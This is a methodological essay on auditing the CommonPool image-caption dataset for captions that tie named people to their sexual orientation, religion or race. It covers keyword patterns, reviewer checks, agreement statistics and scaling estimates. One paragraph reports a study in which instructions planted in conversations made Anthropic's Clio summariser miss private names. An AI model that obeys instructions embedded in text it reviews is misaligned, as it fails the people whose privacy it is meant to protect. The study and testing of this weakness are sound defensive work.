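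One compromise is to require a word for a person straight after the colour word. The pattern `\b(black|white) (man|woman|actor|student)\b`, in which the upright bar means "or", finds "a Black student" and ignores "a black dress". But it misses "Ivo Marrendale, who is Black", and the list of nouns will never be complete.

Hemmatian and colleagues used a language model, RoBERTa, to judge the context. For each subject, they had two people label about 1,500 posts as relevant or irrelevant, and trained the model on the labels. They then wrote patterns to remove irrelevant posts that the model had missed, such as those containing "black-and-white" or naming the television character Walter White. Race needed more rounds of this than sexuality. In a final sample of 150 comments about race, both raters judged 5.3% irrelevant, and at least one judged 8% irrelevant.

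This shows that an auditor can keep "black" and "white" as keywords without getting too many irrelevant matches, such as captions about dresses. I expect worse results on captions, because an eight-word caption gives the model much less context than most Reddit posts do. Hemmatian and colleagues also tuned some of their classifiers to discard borderline posts, but an auditor looking for people should keep borderline captions.

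#### Nationality and ethnicity

"Indian" can refer to citizenship, ancestry, a cuisine or the indigenous peoples of America. Hong and colleagues included it as a keyword but counted only captions in which it described the person. Even then, "Indian cricketer" may mean only that someone plays for India.

If "Indian" is on the list, it is hard to justify leaving out "Korean", "Nigerian" and "Turkish". A list with only some nationalities will make those groups look more exposed than the others. The choice should depend on the law the auditor has in mind. Oregon's privacy act protects national origin, so an audit under that law needs every nationality. The GDPR protects "racial or ethnic origin", and an auditor working under it could reasonably search for nationalities but count them separately.

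#### Dated terms and slurs

The photographs and captions in CommonPool can be much older than the web snapshots they came from. An archive may describe someone as "a Negro schoolteacher" or "a Mohammedan merchant", and if that person is still alive, the old term discloses as much as a modern one would. Searching for dated terms also returns irrelevant captions. Most matches for "Oriental", for example, will be about rugs.

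Word choice also depends on the writer's opinions. King and colleagues give the example of "gay marriage", which supporters now often call "marriage equality". A search that uses only one side's vocabulary will mostly find captions from that side's websites.

The dataset makers' filter for obscene and threatening captions probably removed many that contained slurs. I would still search for slurs, because a caption that applies one to a named person is among the most harmful records an audit could find. The caption may also be wrong about the person, since people use anti-gay slurs against people who aren't gay.

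#### A faith and its members

A caption that discloses someone's religion usually uses the word for a member, so an auditor working from an encyclopaedia's list of religions has to change "Islam" to "Muslim" and "Buddhism" to "Buddhist". Names of religions mostly appear in titles and topics, as in "Tess Quillory lectures on Islam". Leaving them out of the search saves a lot of reading but misses captions like "Tess Quillory, who converted to Islam in 2009".

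Job titles work better as keywords, because "rabbi", "imam" and "nun" rarely appear beside a name without describing someone's religion. Hong and colleagues mention captions that call a religious leader a "rabbi", though they don't say whether the word was on their list. "Jewish" and "Sikh" can each refer to a religion or an ethnic group, so an auditor should decide in advance where to count them. Otherwise, the totals for religion and race won't be comparable with anyone else's.

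#### Other languages

In a random sample of 100,000 CommonPool captions, the 2024 study's software classified 35.5% as English. The 2025 audit searched for English terms, so its list was unsuited to most of the dataset.

Some English keywords also match text in other languages. Hemmatian and colleagues note that "gay" also appears in Spanish, French and Filipino, and they used language-detection software to discard non-English posts. An auditor should keep such matches, because a Spanish caption calling someone "gay" discloses the same fact as an English one.

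Translating the keyword list word for word can miss matches and produce false ones. Spanish has four forms of "Muslim" (musulmán, musulmana, musulmanes, musulmanas), and some websites may omit the accent in the first. "Negro", a dated racial term in English, is the ordinary Spanish word for the colour black, so an English list run on Spanish captions will match many that describe products such as black shoes. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so the usual way of marking the edge of a word in a search pattern doesn't work.

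### Writing the patterns

A plain search for the letters "asian" also finds "Caucasian", and "indian" finds "Indiana". The word-edge marker `\b` prevents both. These patterns show what else an auditor can allow for:

| Pattern | Finds | Doesn't find |
|---|---|---|
| `\basians?\b` | Asian, Asians | Caucasian, Asianartist |
| `\bindians?\b` | Indian, Indians | Indiana, Indianapolis |
| `\blatin[oax]s?\b` | Latino, Latina, Latinx and their plurals | Latine, Latin American |
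| `\bafrican[ -]americans?\b` | African American, African-American | AfricanAmerican, Afro-American |
| `\bbi-?sexuals?\b` | bisexual, bi-sexual | bi |

Square brackets match any one of the characters inside them, so `[ -]` matches either a space or a hyphen. It matches only the keyboard hyphen, though, and web pages also use several dashes that look almost the same. Replacing all of these with keyboard hyphens before the search solves this.

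Dodge and colleagues printed their 22 patterns without word boundaries. As printed, `christians?` would match the surname Christiansen, and `m[ae]n`, meant for "man" and "men", would match "human" and "management". The code that ran the patterns may have added the boundaries, which is another reason to publish code along with patterns.

For a separate analysis, Dodge and colleagues searched for "Jewish" and "Arab" with a space on each side, because that made a very large collection easier to search. This rule is too strict for an audit. It would miss "Methodist" in the baker's caption because a comma follows the word.

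Even `\b` misses some matches, because most pattern software treats underscores and digits as parts of a word. For example, `\bgay\b` doesn't match "gay_activist" or "gay2016". Captions copied from file names often contain such strings, so the auditor should replace underscores with spaces before searching. A hyphen does count as the edge of a word, so `\bafrican\b` also finds "African-American".

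#### Capitals

It is usually right to ignore capitalization, because people type carelessly and many signs and headlines are all in capitals. But a search for "Polish" will then also match "polish", including in captions for the dataset's many pictures of nail polish.

*DMDD* (2023), a project that searched research papers for the names of datasets, ignored capitals only in words that had more than four letters and weren't common English words in lower case. An auditor could use the same rule. "Muslim" would then match with or without its capital, while "Polish" would match only with it. The rule works less well for "Black", since many older captions write the racial term in lower case and online shops often capitalise "Black Dress".

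*DMDD* also allowed an optional space or hyphen between the parts of a name. Exact matching had already found 7,989 of 8,708 known variants, and this rule found 77 more. Even a small gain like this is worth having in an audit, because a pattern takes a minute to write and the records a search misses are not recovered later.

#### Words run together by OCR

OCR software often drops the spaces between words on a sign or poster. If it returns "METHODISTMINISTER", the pattern `\bmethodist\b` finds nothing. Removing the word boundaries (`\b`) fixes this, but removing them from other patterns would make "asian" match "Caucasian" and "jew" match "jewellery".

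An auditor can use different patterns for captions and OCR text. The caption patterns require word boundaries around every keyword. The OCR patterns can omit them for long, distinctive words such as "methodist" and "hispanic", but keep them for short words like "gay". Similarly, allowing one wrong letter does no harm in a long word like "presbyterian", but in "gay" it would also match "day", "guy" and "say".

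Complicated patterns take longer to run, which matters when there are billions of captions. Hemmatian and colleagues first searched the whole Reddit archive for exact keywords, then ran their complicated patterns only on the posts that matched. This order works as long as the first search is looser than the second, because later steps can't recover a post that the first one missed.

### Pairing the word with the name

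A record with a name and a listed word may still say nothing about that person's religion. The auditor needs a rule for deciding which word goes with which name. Consider this invented caption:

> Ivo Marrendale beside Methodist baker Odrick Pellswain at the Tarnley fair, photo by Tess Quillory

The simplest rule pairs the keyword with every name in the same record. Another pairs it only with nearby names, for example those separated from it by at most five words. The strictest rule uses a parser, software that works out the grammar of a sentence, to pair the keyword only with a name it describes.

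| Rule | Who is paired with "Methodist" | Main advantage | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same record | Marrendale, Pellswain and Quillory | Works across captions and pictures | Many false pairs to read |
| Within five words | Marrendale and Pellswain | Quick, and drops distant names such as photo credits | Misses long descriptions |
| Attached by grammar | Pellswain | Usually picks the right person | Fails on fragments and garbled text |

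Pellswain is the only correct match. If the auditor is counting records, all three rules correctly flag this one. But if the caption had read "Ivo Marrendale beside a Methodist baker at the Tarnley fair, photo by Tess Quillory", it would not disclose any named person's religion. The same-record and five-word rules would still flag it, but the grammar rule would reject it.

Hong and colleagues used the same-record rule and applied it across the caption and the text in the picture. This can catch a record whose caption gives only a man's name but whose picture shows him under a banner reading "Gay and proud". The other two rules would miss it because the name and the keyword are in separate texts.

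The five-word rule fails when more than five words separate the name from the fact, as in "Odrick Pellswain, who has run the bakery on the High Street since 1998, is a Methodist". A wider window would catch that caption but would also bring back more false matches on photographers' names. In OCR text, the distance between words means little because the software may return the blocks of text in any order.

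A parser handles Pellswain's long sentence well because it can connect the two ends. It does badly on captions that aren't sentences, such as "Odrick Pellswain, baker, Methodist, Tarnley, 2016", which have hardly any grammar to analyse. It also needs extra software to work out who "he" is in "Odrick Pellswain at his shop. He is a Methodist". A current language model could answer the question directly for most captions, but would cost much more per record.

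The same-record rule was a reasonable choice for the CommonPool sample because it loses the fewest linked records and the auditors read the matches by hand. The full dataset is a thousand times larger, and nobody could read that many matches. An auditor could instead use grammar and distance to find the records in which the keyword clearly describes a named person, read those first, and then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many real disclosures they contain.

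## Checking the matches and rejecting the false ones

Once the search has paired names with listed words, someone has to read each match and decide whether the word describes the person named. Hong and colleagues counted a record only if the word did. They counted "Asian artist", but not "African" or "Indian" when the word referred only to a region or a place of origin.

### Six questions for a reviewer

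This test is short, but two careful people can still apply it differently. It becomes easier to apply consistently as a series of questions, in which the reviewer rejects the match at the first "no":

1. Does the detected name belong to a real person?
2. Does the keyword have its sensitive meaning here? ("Gay" doesn't when it is someone's first name.)
3. Does the keyword describe a person, and not a place, a thing, an organisation or an event?
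4. Is that person the one named?
5. Does the text state the attribute, or does the reader have to guess it?
6. Could the person still be alive?

The reviewer should note which question each match failed. If two hundred matches fail because of the same phrase, the auditor can filter out that phrase before the next search.

Reviewers also need a way to record that they can't tell. For *Development of a natural language-processing application for LGBTQ+ status*, Heslin, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) searched mental health notes from south London for words about sexuality and gender identity. They gave their reviewers four labels: positive, negative, unclear and irrelevant. They also tried to write rules for the reviewers, but the phrasing in the notes varied so much that the rules covered only a small part of the data. An auditor who writes rules for captions should expect the same problem.

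Looking at the picture as well as the text helps reviewers check a match. A drawing suggests a fictional character, and a group photograph may show which person the caption describes. But reviewers shouldn't use the picture to judge anyone's race. The audit covers what the text states, and a guess based on someone's face would add a claim that the record doesn't contain.

### Where false matches come from

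False matches from place names are the easiest to reject. In "Tess Quillory photographs the Indian Ocean at dawn", the word "Indian" refers to the ocean, not to Quillory's ancestry. Software can remove common phrases such as "Indian Ocean" before anyone reads the matches, but it should remove only the phrase, not the whole record. Otherwise the audit would lose "Indian sailor Tess Quillory crosses the Indian Ocean".

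Some keywords are also first names, such as "Gay" in "Gay Ollerenby judges the Tarnley flower show". "Christian" is a common one. The NER model gives the position of each name, so the software can ignore any keyword inside one. This occasionally removes a real disclosure. In the headline "Gay Marrendale brothers open café", an NER model could easily take "Gay Marrendale" for a person's name.

Products, animals and food also produce false matches, as in "Ivo Marrendale with an Asian elephant at Tarnley Zoo", "Odrick Pellswain's Indian chicken curry" and "African print dress by Tess Quillory".

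Fictional characters are harder to rule out. Any reviewer will know Peter Pan, but few will recognise a minor character from a video game. The caption "Silas Fennimarsh, the gay blacksmith of Emberholt" could describe a real man in a real village. Captions about actors cause a related problem, because they can pair a real person's name with the religion of a role, as in "Ivo Marrendale as the rabbi in the Tarnley Players' new musical".

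Organisations and events often have a keyword in their names. The caption "Odrick Pellswain, accountant at Tarnley Methodist Hospital" contains "Methodist" only as part of the employer's name, and hospitals hire accountants of any faith.

Finally, the keyword may describe somebody else. When Heslin and colleagues trained software to do the reviewing, its most common errors included misreading sentences about a patient's relatives and general discussion of LGBTQ+ people. Klein, Meanley and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Using Twitter for PrEP-Related Interventions*, searched Twitter for men who had said there that they were gay or bisexual, and one of the false matches was a post in memory of a murdered gay man. In captions, the name often belongs to the photographer, as in "Asian woman at a laptop, photo by Tess Quillory".

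### Old photographs and the dead

The caption "Josiah Wendlecote, Quaker merchant, 1794" passes every question except the last. It names a real person and states his religion, but he is long dead. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, although EU member states may make their own rules about them. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) says that Japan's privacy law doesn't cover them either.

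Reviewers can easily discard George Washington, as the CommonPool auditors did, but an archive photograph may show people they have never heard of. In the invented caption "Enoch Dallimarsh with the Methodist boys' choir, 1962", Dallimarsh could be a ten-year-old singer, who would have been 73 at the time of the CommonPool audit in 2025, or the elderly choirmaster, who is almost certainly dead.

Many captions don't give a date. Hong and colleagues looked up the earliest recorded date for some image addresses, which helps to show when a picture went online. But a library may have scanned a photograph decades after someone took it. Black-and-white film is only a weak clue to a photograph's age, because photographers still use it.

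A cautious auditor would assume that a person is alive unless the record shows otherwise. One workable rule is to reject a record only if the person would now be over 100. An adult photographed in 1920 would have been at least 123 in 2025, so that record could be rejected. The auditor can keep uncertain cases but report them separately. Searching for each person online would resolve some of these cases, but it would also mean investigating named individuals because of their religion or sexuality. Even a record about someone who has died can affect living people, since a caption that gives a man's ethnicity also reveals information about his children.

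### Borderline cases

An audit can reasonably count "rabbi" as a match because the job implies the religion. A job at a religious institution is weaker evidence. For example, the organist at a Methodist chapel may not be a Methodist.

Hong and colleagues mention "first African American president" among the examples they found. With a name beside it, this phrase passes the test because it describes the person's race, but that information was already widely known. An auditor who wants to know how many people a dataset exposes should count famous people separately from private citizens, because a combined total could consist largely of politicians and actors.

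Attendance at a queer event is the hardest case. Hong and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a couple, with a caption that names a high school student attending such an event. The photograph came from a news article, and the student had supplied it and given an interview, so the auditors had more information than the caption alone. Heslin and colleagues told their reviewers to reject a patient's attendance at an LGBTQ+ event because it wasn't enough information, but they accepted contact with LGBTQ+ support services.

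Heslin and colleagues' rule fits a strict reading of the test. Many straight people go to Pride with friends, and the caption doesn't show why someone is there. The argument for counting these captions is that a hostile reader will conclude anyway that the named person isn't straight, and that person will suffer the consequences whether or not it is true. An auditor can label such records "implied" and give the total with and without them. The choice matters because the CommonPool audit found only 22 records about sexual orientation, so each one is nearly 5% of the total.

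Nationality needs a similar label. *C-REACT* (Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues, 2024) labels 17,281 sentences from American hospital notes and separates direct mentions of race or ethnicity from mentions of a country or language. It puts "Korean female" under country, for example. If an auditor records the exact word in this way, others can later apply their own definition of ethnicity without rereading every caption.

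### Ten captions, from search to decision

Suppose an auditor runs the pattern `\b(asians?|indians?|christians?|rabbis?|gay)\b` on ten invented captions, ignoring capitals. The NER model has correctly found a name in each.

| Caption | Pattern flags | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Asian artist Mirela Tandovar in her studio | Asian | Linked record |
| Tess Quillory leads a trek in the Indian Himalayas | Indian | Reject: a place |
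| Christian Vellacourt wins the Tarnley regatta | Christian | Reject: a first name |
| Odrick Pellswain bakes Indian flatbread | Indian | Reject: food |
| Rabbi Lior Dovrenay opens the new library | Rabbi | Linked record |
| Christian missionary Josiah Wendlecote, 1848 | Christian | Reject: long dead |
| Asian woman at a laptop, photo by Tess Quillory | Asian | Reject: describes someone else |
| Ivo Marrendale, who is gay, walks his dog | gay | Linked record |
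| Bram Hollowick at the Tarnley Gay Pride picnic | Gay | Reject: attendance only |
| Orla Fennimarsh, a Quaker, plants a tree | nothing | Never reaches the reviewer |

The pattern flags nine captions, and three of them are linked records, so its precision is 3/9, or 33%. It misses the only other linked record, the caption about Fennimarsh, so its recall is 3/4, or 75%.

If the auditor decides that attending a Pride picnic counts, precision rises to 4/9 (44%) and recall to 4/5 (80%). Two audits can therefore run the same search and report different precision because they treat borderline cases differently.

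The reviewer can also make mistakes. If the reviewer rejects the rabbi's record, the audit keeps only two of the four linked records, and its recall falls to 50%.

### How many matches are false in practice

Hong and colleagues report how many records they confirmed but not how many matches they read, so the precision of their search isn't clear. Medical researchers have published figures for similar searches because they often need to find patients' sexual orientation in free-text notes.

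Heslin and colleagues began with a broad list of terms, including a wildcard for any word containing "sexual" and the word "straight", which matched sentences like "he went straight to work". They removed common irrelevant phrases automatically, but 90% of the 6,181 matches that reviewers read were still irrelevant. The researchers then made the terms much more specific and drew a new sample of 10,000 matches, of which 14% were positive.

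*The Utility of Clinical Notes for Sexual Minority Health Research* (2020) describes a search of two decades of American veterans' medical notes that found 2.4 million terms related to sexual orientation. Software classified only 18% of them as concerning the patient's own orientation.

Both projects then used software to review most of the matches. Heslin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on 8,000 of their labelled matches and tested it on the other 2,000. Klein and colleagues wrote strict search patterns for phrases in which people describe themselves, such as "gay men like me", and checked 1,000 of the users the patterns found.

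| Search | Raw matches that were right | Precision after software review or strict patterns | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heslin and colleagues | 14% | 95% | 93% |
| *The Utility of Clinical Notes* | 18% | 86% | 80% |
| Klein and colleagues | not given | 85% | not given |

The two recall figures measure different things. Heslin and colleagues measured recall only on text that already contained a keyword, so their 93% doesn't account for people the keywords missed. For the veterans, recall is the share of 2,262 patients with an administrative code for homosexuality whom the system also found through their notes.

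Heslin and colleagues' model did worse in later use. After the model had run on the whole database, an outside checker read 100 random sentences and found that the model was right on 84. With a sample that small, the true figure could be about seven points higher or lower, but that margin doesn't explain the whole drop.

Klein and colleagues' precision of 85% depends partly on what they counted as a false match. Most of the false matches among user profiles were people who mentioned being transgender or nonbinary, whom the project had excluded. One described himself as a "gay trans man", and an audit for sexual orientation would count him as a correct match. The project's search patterns wouldn't work well on captions, though, because someone other than the person pictured usually writes the caption.

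If 14–18% of the matches in the CommonPool sample were right, the auditors would have read roughly 800 to 1,000 matches to find the 142 confirmed records. This estimate is only rough, because a clinical note is nearly always about one known patient, while a caption may name several people or only the photographer. But it suggests that one person could review the sample's matches in a few days, whereas the full dataset would produce close to a million.

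### Whether two reviewers agree

Hong and colleagues don't mention a second reviewer or give a figure for agreement when they describe checking the matches manually. Readers therefore can't tell how often another reviewer would have decided differently.

Heslin and colleagues had two people label every match separately, and a third settled the disagreements. The first two agreed on 76% of the matches they read by hand in the final sample. Agreement rose to 90% when the researchers combined "negative", "unclear" and "irrelevant" into a single "no". Reviewers in a keyword audit make much the same yes-or-no choice.

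Two reviewers can agree on 90% of matches and still disagree on most of those that either one accepted. Suppose they each read the same 100 matches and accept ten, but only five of these are the same. They agree on those five and on 85 rejections, so their agreement is 90%, but they agree on only five of the 15 matches that at least one of them accepted.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, e:

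κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

In the example, both reviewers would accept the same caption by chance 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and reject the same one 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). That makes e 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely. In Minamoto and colleagues' study, two people checked labels for sensitive information in Japanese web pages. They agreed 97% of the time on criminal proceedings, but kappa was only 0.32 because nearly all the labels were correct, which made chance agreement very high. Klein and colleagues' two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.81, probably partly because the strict patterns had already removed most of the confusing posts.

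Agreement also depends on what reviewers have to decide. For the hospital notes, Bear Don't Walk and colleagues asked ten doctors to assign a race and an ethnicity to each sentence, or to mark that it contained no such information. They compared each doctor with the majority of the others on 5,834 sentences. For the categories with at least 300 sentences, every doctor had a kappa above 0.6, and half were above 0.8. Agreement was generally lower on whether a sentence contained any information about ethnicity, which is the kind of decision an audit requires.

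Some doctors also assigned a race or ethnicity to sentences that mentioned only food, a job, immigration status or a war. The dataset's makers don't consider such details evidence of race or ethnicity. Caption reviewers could make the same mistake, so it helps to require them to copy out the exact words that state the attribute.

A second reviewer would add a few days of work for a sample the size of the CommonPool one. Both reviewers should read all the matches, including those the other rejected. If the second reviewer sees only the matches the first accepted, the check will catch false matches but miss true ones that the first reviewer rejected.

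### Language models as reviewers

Language models could read far more matches than people can. A study from September 2026 gives a good idea of how well they distinguish words used to describe race from other uses of the same words. California requires prosecutors to make their initial charging decision from a police report with race, names and skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, software they had built to remove these details using the language model GPT-4.1.

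The bc2 software had to remove "black" when it described a suspect but keep it when it described the suspect's clothes. The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states and ran the main test on 1,067 of them, each with an account of at least 250 words and no details blacked out before release. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then searched the edited text for anything bc2 had missed. It was told that neither "black hoodie" nor "black eye" reveals someone's race.

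Before editing, 25.5% of the reports (about 270) explicitly mentioned someone's race or ethnicity. The researchers' 2019 software, which used regular expressions and named-entity recognition, left at least one such mention in 7.0% of all the reports (about 75). The first version of bc2 left one in 0.5%, and the current version in 0.2% (about two reports).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2019 software, which needed adjusting for each police force but wasn't adjusted. The researchers also used the same reports to find bc2's mistakes and to measure the improvement. One fix was to add abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man to the model's instructions. An auditor would similarly have to read some captions to learn what the instructions should cover.

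There is less evidence on wrongly flagged words. Walia and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a person's height, hair length or county, none of which bc2 was supposed to remove. They don't report how often bc2 removed harmless uses of "black". A human reviewer checked 103 documents to correct for GPT-5.5's errors, but only 25 of these were as long as the reports in the main test. The 0.2% figure therefore depends heavily on using one language model to evaluate another.

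Another test in the same study was closer to an audit's task. GPT-5.5 had to find the people arrested in each police report and give their recorded race. It achieved 92% precision and 93% recall on 160 reports that the researchers had labelled by hand. These scores are good, but police reports often have a labelled box for race, which captions don't.

Minamoto and colleagues used named-entity recognition to find the 1.06 million texts that contained a name among 2.61 million Japanese web texts from Common Crawl. They then had two small language models look for sensitive information about an identifiable person in those texts, and checked 100 of the results from each. Precision was 32% for Swallow (8 billion parameters) and 11% for Gemma 2 (9 billion). It rose to 55% when they kept only texts that both models had flagged and required high confidence from Gemma.

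A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then reviewed the remaining 2,373 texts and accepted about half. Two people checked 954 of its labels, all concerning health, crime or disability, and found 90% correct on average. They didn't check its labels for race (89 texts), creed (50) or LGBT status (65). The small models date from 2024 and newer ones should do better, but an auditor shouldn't choose a model only because it needs little computing power.

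Language models can also make mistakes when the text they are reviewing looks like an instruction. Pham and colleagues tested this on Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models without revealing private details. When they added harmless requests to the conversations, such as to keep an unusual name unchanged, Clio became up to four times more likely to miss names that look like words for other things. Text from screenshots and posters often contains instructions, so an auditor should clearly mark where each record begins and ends, and test the model on some records that contain commands.

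The safest way to use a language model is to have it sort the matches and have people check samples of both the accepted and the rejected ones. Suppose a model reads 10,000 matches and accepts 1,000. People read 200 of the accepted matches and find that 180 are correct, which suggests about 900 linked records among the 1,000. They also read 200 of the 9,000 rejected matches and find four that the model should have accepted. That 2% error rate suggests the model missed about 180 more linked records.

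This second estimate is very uncertain, because with four errors in a sample of 200, the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 450. Any extra reading time is better spent on the rejected matches, because people will probably read all the accepted ones anyway before reporting them.

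## What the CommonPool audit found, and how its counts scale

Of the 142 linked records in the CommonPool sample, 22 connect a full name to a sexual orientation, 42 to a religion and 81 to a race or ethnicity. These add up to 145, so two or three records fall into more than one category. Hong and colleagues downloaded the sample in April 2025 and published their audit in the proceedings of the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law in March 2026.

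| Attribute stated | Confirmed records | From news sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 22 | 8 (36.4%) |
| Religion | 42 | 15 (35.7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 81 | 14 (17.3%) |

### Where the records came from

The percentages are imprecise. With only 22 records about sexual orientation, the true share from news sites could be anywhere from about 17% to 59%. The share for race is probably truly lower than for the other two groups, because chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

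Many of the other records about race and religion came from image-hosting sites and blogs. Hong and colleagues sorted the websites by hand and used Cloudflare's domain directory to identify the image hosts. CommonPool stores the address of each picture but not of the page it appeared on. A newspaper that keeps its photographs with an outside host could therefore be put in the wrong group, so the real share from news sites may be higher.

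Where a record came from affects how a company could defend using it. California's and Oregon's privacy acts don't cover some information from widely distributed media, so the company could argue that news captions are exempt. That argument is weaker for a picture on an image host, because it's often impossible to tell who uploaded it or whether the person shown agreed.

### Public figures and disguised examples

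Hong and colleagues published only a few of the records, and disguised them by replacing names, paraphrasing captions, redacting faces and adding false details. They then checked that searching for the new text didn't lead back to the original. This protects the people in the pictures, but it also means other researchers can't use the examples to learn how real captions are worded or to test whether a different search would have found those records.

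The examples include the student at a queer event, but many of the records about race and religion concern celebrities or religious leaders, though it is unclear how many.

Famous people appear often enough to account for a large part of the total. In the same sample, about 113,000 records mention someone on the auditors' celebrity list, roughly 800 times the 142 linked records. Checking the names in those 142 records against the list would quickly give a rough split between public figures and everyone else.

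### Faces beside the names

All but three of the 142 pictures show a human face. In CommonPool as a whole, the dataset's own face detector found at least one face in only about a quarter of 100,000 random pictures. Most of these records therefore contain both a name and a face that could identify someone.

Of the 139 pictures with faces, 119 come with the face positions that the download script needs for blurring. Anyone who downloads the other 20 with the default settings gets a visible face, a full name and a sensitive attribute in each record.

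The detector covered 86% of these pictures, slightly below the 91% recall measured by CommonPool's makers. With so few pictures, chance could explain most of the difference. The 86% may also be too high, because in a group photograph the detector can box one face but miss the person named in the caption. Hong and colleagues don't say whether they checked for this.

### Matches read and unread

The auditors didn't publish how many keyword matches they read, so readers can't calculate the precision of their search. Presidio's "demographics" counts can't replace the missing number, because they aren't counts of matches for the auditors' keywords and they include words with no name nearby.

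It's also unclear whether the auditors read every match in this part of the work, which they call "an initial exploration". If they read only some, the same search would have produced more than the 142 they confirmed. They say they couldn't go through all of the roughly 14,000 additional caption matches in their separate search for résumés, so they may have read only some of the matches here too.

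Hong and colleagues present their audit as a lower bound. That was enough for their legal argument, because privacy laws can apply even when a dataset contains only a small amount of sensitive information. The audit is less useful for comparing groups, because the published counts aren't broken down by faith or ethnic group. A reader can't tell, for example, whether the 42 records about religion are mostly about Christians or spread across many faiths.

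### From the sample to the whole dataset

The auditors used their sample to estimate how many résumés and unblurred faces are in all of CommonPool. They did not publish a similar estimate for linked records, though the calculation is short.

Their sample is the "small" version of CommonPool. Gadre and colleagues made it by randomly drawing 1.28 billion of the full dataset's 12.8 billion records, then 128 million of those, then 12.8 million of those. Every record therefore had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample. Multiplying the sample's 142 linked records by 1,000 gives about 142,000 in the full dataset, or one in every 90,000.

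Another random 12.8 million records would have contained a few more or a few less. When the records are rare, their number varies from sample to sample by roughly its own square root, which for 142 is 11.9. A 95% range extends 1.96 times that distance in each direction:

142 ± 1.96 × 11.9 ≈ 119 to 165

The exact calculation uses the Poisson distribution, the standard description of how counts of rare events vary, and gives 120 to 167. These are the results for the full dataset:

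| Linked records | In the sample | Estimate for CommonPool | 95% sampling range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 22 | 22,000 | 14,000–33,000 |
| Religion | 42 | 42,000 | 30,000–57,000 |
| Race or ethnicity | 81 | 81,000 | 64,000–101,000 |
| Any of these | 142 | 142,000 | 120,000–167,000 |
| Any of these, with a face and no face box | 20 | 20,000 | 12,000–31,000 |

The ranges cover only sampling error, the chance variation in which records were sampled. They estimate how many records the same auditors would have confirmed if they had applied the same procedure to all 12.8 billion. That procedure would still miss names the software can't detect and faiths that aren't on the keyword list. A larger sample would narrow the ranges but wouldn't correct these omissions, so the real number of linked records could easily be well above 167,000.

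#### Captions whose pictures have gone

The face count suggests that the auditors undercounted captions whose image links had failed. About 21% of the links failed, but their captions stayed in the table, where the auditors could have searched them. If they had counted those captions at the same rate as the rest, about 30 of the 142 records would have had no picture, but 139 have a picture with a face in it.

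The auditors probably counted only records whose images they could see, though they may have opened a few by hand, since some links that refused the download script worked in a browser. If so, the 142 records came from about 10.1 million, not 12.8 million. Dividing 142,000 by the share of links that worked, 78.6%, gives about 181,000, assuming that captions without a working image disclose as much as the others. That assumption seems fair, because when Hong and colleagues compared the two groups using the dataset's stored metadata, the failed images had only slightly more detected faces on average.

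#### Records and people

The 142,000 figure is an estimate of records, not people, and one person can appear in many records. CommonPool's makers removed duplicates only where both the image address and the caption matched, so one photograph with one caption can appear many times under different addresses. Public figures also appear in many different photographs.

A random sample of records is more likely to include people named in many records. Someone named in 1,000 linked records would appear in the sample about once on average, while someone named in a single record has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing. The private citizens in the sample therefore represent many more people than the celebrities do. Suppose 100 of the 142 records concern celebrities with about 500 linked records each, and the other 42 concern people with one record each. The full dataset would then contain about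 200 such celebrities and 42,000 private citizens.

The real proportions are unknown, because the audit counts unique records and not the different people in them.

#### Filtered versions

Many developers won't train on the whole pool. The best filter that Gadre and colleagues tried kept 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion records. They released the filtered records as a separate dataset, DataComp-1B. A model trained on it classified 79.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the unfiltered pool.

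If the filter removed linked records at the same rate as everything else, about 15,500 would remain in DataComp-1B. The true number could be higher because the filter keeps only English captions, which removes much of the pool but hardly any of the records found by an audit that worked in English. It could also be lower because the filter favours pictures that resemble those in ImageNet, a collection organised mostly around objects and animals, and this may remove many portraits. Anyone who has the addresses of the 142 records could check how many of them remain by looking them up in DataComp-1B.

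### The résumé search

Some of the keyword matches pointed to job seekers' résumés, so Hong and colleagues ran a separate search for résumés. They searched the text that OCR had extracted from the images for "resume", "curriculum vitae", "cv" and "cover letter", and excluded anything with filler such as "lorem ipsum" or "sample text". For this search, they published the count at each step.

| Step | Left after it |
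|---|---|
| Text matched the search | 3,770 |
| Picture downloaded | 3,634 |
| Legible document, not clearly about a fake person | 805 |
| Matched to a person with an online presence | 168 |

About 22% of the downloaded pictures appeared to be real résumés or similar documents, and 4.6% passed the final check. Readers can use these percentages to calculate what is missing for the linked records.

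For that check, the auditors looked for a public LinkedIn profile or a news report with the same name and at least three other details from the document. If an invented résumé for Odrick Pellswain listed a bakery in Tarnley, a catering college and a graduation year of 1998, a LinkedIn profile with his name, town, college and year would count as a match. This is a stricter test than the linked records had to meet, since nobody reports having checked that the people named in those captions exist.

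The 168 documents scale to an estimated 136,000 to 200,000 in the full dataset. Hong and colleagues widened this range with a Bonferroni correction, which accounts for the higher chance of getting at least one range wrong when calculating several 95% ranges. The method used above for linked records, which lacks this correction, would give 144,000 to 195,000.

The lower end has become the headline figure. UW School of Law's *Focus on Faculty* notice about the publication gives it as "an estimated 136,000 résumé images", omitting "at least" and the condition that the person has an online presence. The best single estimate from the sample is 168,000.

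Even that estimate undercounts real people's résumés. Many job seekers have a private LinkedIn profile or none, so their documents were counted only among the 805 that looked real. If all 805 were genuine, the full dataset would contain about 805,000, but some are probably convincing templates with invented names. The estimate also leaves out about 14,000 more pictures that had the search words in their captions rather than in the text inside the image.

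#### What the résumés disclose

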